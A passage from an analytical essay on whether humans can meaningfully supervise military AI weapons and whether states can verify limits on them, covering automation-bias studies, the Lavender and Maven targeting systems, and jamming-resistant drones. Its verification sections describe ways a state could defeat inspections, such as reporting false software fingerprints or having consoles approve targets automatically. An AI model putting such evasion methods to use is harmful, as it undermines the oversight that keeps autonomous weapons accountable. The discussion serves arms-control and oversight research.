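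The second look failed because it was a general switch rather than a decision about a particular target. Requiring separate approval for each track would have stopped the launch until someone approved that track. But all three sites had made the same mistake, so someone might have approved it anyway. Hawley also points out that ballistic missile engagements are too fast and complex for a person to take part in directly.

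The risk also depended on the type of war. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* argues that automatic fire would have made more sense under heavy missile attack, but the coalition soon controlled the air. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 coalition sorties and nine ballistic missile attacks. Even a system that mistook only one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile would have raised about ten false alarms, roughly as many as there were real attacks.

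Crews still make such mistakes. In December 2024 an American warship shot down a US Navy Super Hornet during operations against the Houthis in Yemen. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. Some sailors already knew the target might be friendly, so the delay came from people failing to act on that information rather than from the speed of the weapon.

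### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simplified flight task and gave some of them a computer aid. Students with the aid noticed only 59 per cent of the events it failed to report, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65 per cent of the time, even though reliable instruments contradicted it.

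The effect is usually smaller among professionals. *Automation Bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) pooled studies of computer advice, mostly in medicine, and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent.

An experiment closer to targeting found much stronger deference. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024), 558 people briefly saw images of enemies and civilians and chose whom a drone should attack. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people changed their answer in roughly two-thirds of cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent. However, they could not look at the image again, so deferring to the robot was more reasonable than it would be for an operator with a live video feed.

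How readily people defer to AI seems to depend on how much they know about it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge deferred to it too readily, and this bias levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course could therefore make operators trust AI more without making them better at noticing its errors.

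The newest evidence is more encouraging. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the US Military Academy with the general public, in what it calls the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The military group was less susceptible to the bias and judged the AI's abilities more accurately. This supports training as a remedy, but an experiment cannot reproduce the conditions of a tired crew that believes a missile is a minute away. The paper also notes that some risks come from senior officers' decisions rather than an operator's bias. The Army, for example, had taught the Patriot crew to trust the machine.

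### Measuring the human share

An alert and unbiased operator may still contribute very little. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure how much. Let $Y$ be the machine's classification of an object and $X$ the operator's choice to attack or not. The human share of the outcome is

$$\text{Resp} = \frac{H(X \mid Y)}{H(X)}.$$

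Here $H(X)$ is the entropy of the choice, which measures how hard it is to predict. For two options with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, it is $-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. The numerator, $H(X \mid Y)$, measures how hard the choice is to predict once the machine's classification is known. If the operator always follows the machine, the classification determines the choice, so the share is zero.

Suppose the machine marks half of all vehicles as targets, and the operator overrules one in 100 of its decisions, equally often for vehicles it marked and vehicles it didn't. Then $H(X)$ is 1 and $H(X \mid Y)$ is about 0.08, so the human share is 8 per cent. If the operator overrules one decision in ten, the share rises to 47 per cent.

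Douer and Meyer apply the model to a weapon when one object in five is a real target. They assume the operator has some independent evidence and combines it with the machine's advice as well as possible. If the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the human share falls below 20 per cent. If it is more than three times as good, the share is close to zero. The operator follows the machine because it is usually right, not because of bias.

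This is a useful warning against counting every human approval as control. But the share measures influence, not good judgment. An operator who ignored the screen and tossed a coin would score 100 per cent, because the choice would not depend on the machine's classification. The model also leaves out time pressure, so a veto and an approval can get the same score, although they work very differently when an operator has 20 munitions to watch.

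A case from an Israeli cheese factory shows why following the machine can be rational. Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, studied an alert that tells a worker when a milk tank is empty and ready for cleaning. It is right 99.975 per cent of the time. Checking an empty tank costs 750 shekels, while cleaning a full one ruins 5,040 shekels' worth of milk and detergent. When the alert shows an empty tank but the worker thinks it is full, the worker is right in only about one case in 445. The expected cost of checking is therefore about 748 shekels, against 11 for trusting the alert. The worker should always comply, so the human share of responsibility is zero.

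That conclusion depends on how serious a mistake is. If cleaning a full tank cost about 66 times as much, the worker should check whenever the alert seemed wrong. An army that values civilian lives highly enough should therefore have people check even a very reliable machine, provided they have an independent way to notice its errors.

The researchers described a ruined tank to five employees. The control-room operator assigned the worker little responsibility, but the shift supervisor and senior managers assigned the worker full responsibility. Five people are too few to prove much, but *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) also found in laboratory experiments that people assign more responsibility to others than to themselves. An officer who approves a machine's targets could take the blame for a decision they contributed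 almost nothing to.

### Lavender and Maven

Software also helps to choose targets for ordinary bombs and missiles. With Lavender, an Israeli system of this kind, people approve and carry out the strikes, so it is not an autonomous weapon. But they may have checked its output only briefly.

The main allegations come from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, whom Yuval Abraham interviewed for *'Lavender'*, a 2024 article in +972 Magazine. They said that the AI system Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, and that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man.

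If these figures are right, one person could review the whole list in about 26 eight-hour days. About 3,700 of the names would be wrong, and checking the target's sex would not catch any of the men listed by mistake.

In an April 2024 statement to The Guardian, Israel's military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently to confirm that it is lawful. But an official from Israel's signals intelligence unit had said in a public talk in 2023 that the unit used machine learning to find Hamas members during the 2021 fighting.

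The database's existence and the earlier use of machine learning are therefore well documented. The error rate, the length of the list and the 20-second checks remain allegations, though they are detailed and come from several people who said they had direct experience. A written rule that analysts must check each target doesn't refute the allegation about the 20-second checks, which is that analysts didn't have time to follow such a rule properly.

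The best figures on Maven, the American targeting software, are from before the war with Iran. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reported that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps had set a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. With Maven, a team of about 20 could work as efficiently as the more than 2,000 people who did the job during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If all 20 spent the whole hour on those decisions, each would have 72 seconds per decision. That figure is based on the corps's goal, not on a record of what happened in battle.

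Evidence from the Iran war is thinner. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites press reports about Claude's use inside Maven, but those reports do not establish how long people examined its suggestions or whether Claude caused a wrongful strike. The Pentagon says a human is always in the loop for critical decisions, but that would be true even if the person approved each target after three seconds.

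### When jamming cuts the link

In Ukraine the supervisor often loses contact with the weapon altogether. Many small attack drones now have software for the last part of the flight. The operator flies the drone towards the target and marks the target on the screen. The software then tracks the target in the camera image and steers the drone into it, even if jamming cuts the link.

Bondar (2025), in the CSIS report *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, estimates that this software raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Her figures rely heavily on Ukrainian sources rather than controlled trials, but they explain why armies want the software. An army whose drones succeed 15 per cent of the time needs five times as many to hit the same number of targets as an army whose drones succeed 75 per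 cent of the time.

A drone that loses its link 500 metres from the target and flies at 25 metres per second has no human control for the last 20 seconds. If a soldier surrenders or a child appears in that time, nobody can stop the attack. But a person chose the target and saw it shortly before impact, so the loss of supervision is no greater than with many guided missiles, and much smaller than with an artillery shell fired at a target out of sight.

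If a drone chooses its own target after losing contact, as the Russian V2U reportedly can, no person has seen the target or can object to it. Reports on the V2U describe what it can do but don't establish how often it has attacked without an operator.

### Can better design and training restore supervision?

Much of this evidence concerns bad conditions that armies could change, starting with the number of weapons per operator. If each operator supervises four munitions, five operators can supervise the 20 in the example. Most small attack drones have needed more people than that, with at least one pilot each. When weapons search slowly and keep their communications link, armies could remedy a shortage of human attention by paying for more operators, so the shortage is not a good reason to give up supervision.

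Better displays would also help. Rogers needed to see on his main screen whether the aircraft was climbing, and Crowe recommended adding this. Patriot's designers gave its operators few chances to influence an automatic engagement. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that militaries get confusing interfaces, and more accidents, when operators can comment on software only during final testing, because by then it is too late to change the basic design. But a good interface is not enough by itself. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. It also compares Patriot with the Navy's Aegis system to show how an organisation's policies affect this bias.

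Training is probably the most neglected remedy. Breaking Defense quotes Hawley as arguing that a highly automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". A Patriot commander described the job to Hawley's laboratory as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic. Regular drills with false targets would give crews practice in overruling the system, which the Tornado inquiry found they had lacked. The drills would also give commanders a record of how often each crew catches an error.

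None of this gives a person enough time to judge each incoming missile in a large attack. In such an attack, people can supervise only by deciding when to turn automatic fire on and off and what it may attack. The F/A-18 accident shows that they also need to know exactly what each switch does.

Fibre-optic cable can restore some of the lost links. Russia and Ukraine both use drones that trail a thin cable, which radio jamming cannot affect. The operator keeps a clear picture until impact and can turn the drone away at the last moment. The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag or break, so it won't suit every mission. It has spread because it helps drones hit their targets, but it also keeps a person in control.

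## Can other states check that the limits are there?

Most limits on a weapon leave no visible sign. Two munitions can have the same wings, camera and warhead even though one waits for an operator's approval and the other attacks on its own. A fibre-optic cable trailing from a drone is an exception, because an enemy can see it and infer that someone may be at the other end.

A government can check its own weapons by reading their code, running trials and questioning the engineers. A rival's inspectors would need much the same access, and would also learn from it how to defeat the weapons. Even then, they could vouch for the weapons only until they left, because the owner could then load different software.

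The physicists Gubrud and Altmann (2013) warned in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that turning a remotely controlled weapon into an autonomous one might take no more than a software switch. They considered it "virtually impossible" to verify that a weapon's software contains no such option.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

Monitoring has to reveal enough to catch cheating, but what it reveals can also help the other side win a war. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), Coe and Vaynman argue that this trade-off is the main obstacle to arms control, even between states that would both save money by agreeing.

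In their model, one state might secretly arm and another monitors it. Suppose an attempt to cheat costs $k$ and succeeds within a month with probability $\lambda$. Monitors detect an attempt with probability $\tau$. Let $S$ be the most that the agreement can offer the first state, and $G$ what the state would gain from successful cheating, both compared with having no agreement. The state loses $S$ if the attempt succeeds, because everyone then sees the new weapons, and also if the attempt fails and monitors detect it. Leaving aside the lower value of future gains, the state will comply if

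$$[\lambda+\tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \ge \lambda G-k.$$

With $G=10$, $S=2$ and $k=0.2$, monitors must detect at least a third of attempts to cheat if cheating has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding each month, and 88 per cent if the chance is 20 per cent. Faster cheating therefore requires much closer monitoring, and loading software that engineers have already tested in secret is among the fastest ways to cheat. Monitoring may be even harder than the model suggests, because a drone looks the same after it stops waiting for approval.

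Monitoring can also reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better to attack or arm than to keep the agreement. No deal is possible if deterring cheating requires that much monitoring. For a target-recognition model, even a little monitoring can reveal too much, because anyone who has the parameters can search for a paint pattern that fools every weapon using them.

Rival states have sometimes agreed on inspections that protect their military secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting almost any Soviet missile site at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a class of land-based missiles, allowed more limited inspections. At one production plant, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the technical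 details of permitted missiles. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors also measured neutrons to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked identical from outside.

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is the opposite case. Inspectors looking for banned weapons needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had hidden the weapons programmes. That office also protected Saddam, and the CIA, which was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, had placed agents in inspection teams. Iraq obstructed the inspectors, American officials took this as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Iraq had no such weapons. Coe and Vaynman think the war would not have happened without the trade-off. This is hard to prove, but captured recordings show Saddam's officials discussing the risk that inspections posed to the regime.

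Autonomous weapons resemble the Iraqi case more closely, because the evidence of compliance and the military secrets are in the same files. Fujimoto and Benz point out that no physical measurement can yet check an AI system the way the neutron detector checked a missile.

### Records that the owner keeps

Gubrud and Altmann therefore propose checking attacks rather than weapons. Every operator's console and every remotely operated weapon would carry a "glass box", a recorder with a published design. It would work as follows:

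1. When an operator orders an attack, the console saves what the operator saw, the commands, a video of the operator's hands, and codes for the operator and the responsible commander.
2. The console's box computes a digital fingerprint of this record and stamps it with the time.
3. It sends the fingerprint and time to the weapon's box, which separately logs when the weapon fires.
4. The owner keeps the record. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically and copy only the fingerprints and times.
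5. If evidence suggests that an attack was illegal, the organisation asks for the record and checks that it still matches the fingerprint.

The method largely avoids the trade-off, since nobody can reconstruct a video from its fingerprint. Gubrud and Altmann say that even someone who stole the database of fingerprints would learn nothing useful. That is slightly too optimistic, because the times would show how many attacks were ordered from each console and when.

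A proposal for nuclear warheads might reduce disclosure further. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Zhukov, 2025) describes a "passport" of sealed entries covering a warhead's whole life, and a mathematical technique for proving a statement about an entry without revealing the rest. A drone's owner might use the same technique to prove that an operator had ten seconds to decide, without showing the video.

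Both sides would also have to trust the organisation that holds the fingerprints. Coe and Vaynman note that a third party could avoid the trade-off by reporting only whether a state had complied, but rivals have rarely relied on one. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* counts 61 verification mechanisms in two-party treaties, and in 58 of them the parties inspected each other.

### One attack, from the order to the finding

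Suppose a drone fires a missile at a truck and kills four farmers. Their government says that the drone chose the target itself.

The operator presses the button at 14:32:04. The console's box stamps the fingerprint and sends it to the drone, whose box logs the launch at 14:32:06. The drone then flies home. A month later, inspectors copy the logs from both boxes on a routine visit. The farmers' government submits missile fragments and a phone video of the explosion, and the organisation asks the drone's owner for its record.

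The fingerprint matches, and the order is timestamped two seconds before the launch. This shows that the order came first only if the two boxes' clocks agree to within two seconds. The saved video shows the truck was on the operator's screen for nine seconds. The inspectors find that someone at that console ordered the attack, so the owner did not break a ban on autonomous attacks. The attack may still have been unlawful, and the video is evidence on that question.

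The boxes could also have led the inspectors to other findings:

| What the inspectors find | What they can conclude |
|---|---|
| The record does not match its fingerprint | Someone changed or replaced the record |
| The drone's box logged a launch with no earlier order | The drone fired without an order from a registered console |
| No registered box logged a launch at that time | The weapon was unregistered, or belonged to someone else |
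| The owner refuses to produce the record | Nothing certain, so the treaty must set a penalty for refusing |

The easiest way for a state to cheat is to use a weapon it never registered. Investigators would then have to work from the wreckage after an attack. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) draws on drone forensics to propose such checks. Investigators may be able to identify the manufacturer from the wreckage, but they are less likely to learn whether anyone approved the target.

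Loitering munitions are also hard to check because they destroy their own boxes when they hit. Only the console's log would remain, and it could show that someone gave an order but not that the munition waited for it. Gubrud and Altmann also accept that it is difficult to prove which person gave a command. A state could program a console to approve targets automatically, although to hide this it would need convincing video of an operator at the moment of each attack.

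The method also wouldn't detect poor supervision. On 28 February 2026, an American missile destroyed a school in Minab, Iran. Iranian authorities recorded 168 deaths. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) cite a Military Times investigation and say the likely cause was outdated data in the Maven targeting system, which still listed the school as a military compound. If a person approved that strike, perfect engagement records would still show human control.

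### Fingerprints of approved software

A fingerprint of the software could show which program a weapon contains before an attack, whereas engagement records show what happened during one. Inspectors would record the fingerprint of an approved version and later compare it with the fingerprints of weapons in storage. They wouldn't need to check every weapon. If a state had altered 1 per cent of a large stock, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one altered weapon.

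A matching fingerprint proves that two files are the same only if the weapon reports its fingerprint correctly. A weapon could be built to run one program and report the fingerprint of another. Engineers can make this harder with remote attestation, in which a separate chip measures the software and signs the result. Cloud-computing companies already use this method. But a drone's owner may keep it in a hangar for years, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges that the gap between these commercial systems and one that could resist a state with physical access "remains substantial".

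Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that rival blocs could each supply a security chip for the same device, which would lock if the chips' outputs differed. Neither bloc would then have to trust the other's chip. They think similar hardware might eventually verify how a military drone makes decisions, but call the idea "quite speculative". Nobody knows how to stop the owner from swapping in an unrestricted chip when war begins, or how a rival could check the installation without learning too much about the weapon.

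Someone also has to check that the approved version obeys its limits, which brings back the trade-off. They have to repeat the check every time engineers retrain the model.

States could avoid much of this by fingerprinting only the runtime monitor, which doesn't change when the model does. Publishing the monitor's code would reveal little about how the weapon recognises targets, and the coordinates for each mission could stay secret. Inspectors would still have to open some weapons to confirm that the firing circuit runs through the monitor. They would learn nothing about the model's error rate, but a rival could at least check that a twenty-minute timer exists.

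### Inspections, physical limits and chips

Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* considers how states could verify limits on military AI more generally. Intrusive inspections would let outsiders examine facilities and software. Inspectors could prove a good deal about a weapon on the day of the visit, but Lamberth and Scharre call inspections a weak option unless states can prevent quick updates afterwards.

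Devices that continuously monitored the software could raise an alarm after every change. But an army might update its software for ordinary reasons just before a war, and its rival might read the alarm as a sign of attack. Lamberth and Scharre also suggest putting the required code in read-only memory.

States could also limit features that outsiders can see and that are hard to change, such as size, payload and endurance. Those worried about swarms of small drones that attack people could ban all small armed drones, whether or not a person controls them. Cold War treaties similarly restricted whole classes of missiles because it was harder to check which ones carried nuclear warheads.

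A ban on small armed drones is easier to verify because any such drone would be a violation. But it wouldn't ensure that larger weapons are supervised, and it would forbid the supervised small drones that the armies in Ukraine depend on. A limit on how long a munition can fly seems more acceptable, and software can't override it, because a munition with fuel for only twenty minutes can't search for six hours.

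States could also set rules for visible behaviour, such as how an uncrewed warship acts near other ships. A rival could observe a violation without seeing the ship's code, but good behaviour in peacetime wouldn't show what the ship would do after a software update.

Controls on computing hardware depend on the fact that few companies make advanced chips. They could make it harder to train the largest models, but they are poorly suited to restricting target recognition. Lamberth and Scharre report that the computing power needed to reach a given standard on ImageNet, a widely used test of image recognition, halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021, a reduction by a factor of about 4,000. Running a trained model takes much less computing power than training it, so a state could put one in thousands of drones without a large data centre.

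### Verification research in 2026

Most of the new research concerns data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for detecting forbidden uses of AI chips at monitored sites. Seven include on-site inspectors, and only four include checks built into the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses the problem of trusting the hardware that checks data entering and leaving a group of AI computers. These methods might help verify a limit on a large planning model in a data centre, but they may not work for drones, which move from place to place.

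Fujimoto and Benz propose testing whether computing power predicts risk more closely in military AI than in AI generally. If it does, limiting computing power would be useful. A closer link is plausible for large models that plan campaigns but doubtful for a small drone that attacks trucks. Fujimoto and Benz also want states to agree on which parts of a system, such as its code, training data or logs, inspectors may examine.

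*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a national register of autonomous military systems that would include the state of each system's model. A system could lose its registration after an unauthorised learning update. The register is designed for a country's own forces, and the paper leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper, but a treaty organisation could use a similar register of model fingerprints.

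In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) doubts that better technology will be enough. Writing about limits on training frontier models, he argues that the analysis that detects cheating can also extract secrets from harmless-looking data. States then share less, so their rivals have more doubt about compliance and demand more access. He wants monitoring systems that separate evidence of compliance from other information and let the inspected state check what the systems collected. Fingerprinting only the monitor would come close to this standard.

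Even with good technology, governments would have to decide how much doubt to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that neither number came from a technical expert. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that required inspections.

### Why a state might want no limits

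Verification matters most when a state gains a lot by cheating. A drone that can finish an attack despite jamming hits far more often, and an army whose weapons don't wait for human approval can use more of them at once. Each side may therefore fear that the other will remove the limits first.

A weapon that nobody can recall can also strengthen a threat. The Etzionis, who proposed the AI Guardians, take this argument from the economist Thomas Schelling, who described how a negotiator can gain by giving up the ability to back down. Suppose a state would gain 10 by seizing an island and lose 50 if its rival retaliated. If it thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that the rival's leader would dare to retaliate, the expected loss is 5 and the invasion looks worthwhile. If the rival's weapons retaliate automatically and work 95 per cent of the time, the expected loss is 47.5, which is far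 more than the gain.

The threat works only if the other side knows that nobody can call the weapons off, so a state relying on it would want inspectors to see that human control was missing. The threat also depends on the machine correctly identifying an attack. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missiles, as Fujimoto and Benz recount. An automatic response would have made the threat more credible, but it would also have removed the person who caught the error.

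The leading military powers have been reluctant to accept even political commitments. Hiebert reports that China, Israel, Russia and the United States declined to sign a declaration at a summit on military AI in Spain. The November 2026 mandate for further talks does not commit them to inspections.

Even without inspections, fear of retaliation can restrain states. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study of 48 wars between states that found reciprocity was central to whether they obeyed the laws of war. But reciprocity is fragile when accidents look like violations. In August 1940 German bombers hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and the two sides abandoned their restraint in bombing cities. A weapon that attacked the wrong convoy because of an error in its recognition model could have a similar effect. Engagement records might help by letting an honest state show what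 its operator had seen and ordered.

### Rules that nobody verifies

Some critics conclude that a ban nobody can verify is worthless, because dishonest states would gain an advantage over those that obeyed it. Gubrud and Altmann reply that states regularly respect several bans with no compliance measures, including those on expanding bullets and blinding lasers. Wan and colleagues found that nearly 40 per cent of 128 arms-control agreements had no oversight. They regard such agreements as fragile, and although the figure shows that states sign them, it doesn't measure whether states comply.

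These examples show that an unverified rule can survive, but they are easy cases. Lamberth and Scharre observe that arms control succeeds most often for weapons that are not especially valuable. An army can give up blinding lasers with little harm, but it might lose a battle without drones that work through jamming. The 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions, which many armies value, has 111 signatories. Russia and Ukraine have both used these weapons, and neither the United States nor China has signed. Wan and colleagues still think the treaty made using them more damaging to a state's reputation.

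Domestic law can add some assurance, because a secret breach would require programmers, testers and crews to break the law and stay quiet. Gubrud and Altmann would require soldiers and citizens to report violations. They also argue that a state would struggle to hide the large trials that a major autonomous weapon needs, although this is less true of a small drone. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a U.S. Senate committee approved text in 2026 that would forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. The text would also create a repository of failures and near misses. If such a law passes, a rival state can read it but can't see how officials apply it to classified weapons.

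An army's self-interest gives it more reason to keep some limits than others. It gives up little by freezing its models during missions, so a rival has some reason to believe that it will keep doing so. But a rule against attacking without a working radio link hampers an army most under heavy jamming, when its rival is also least able to tell whether anyone is still in control.
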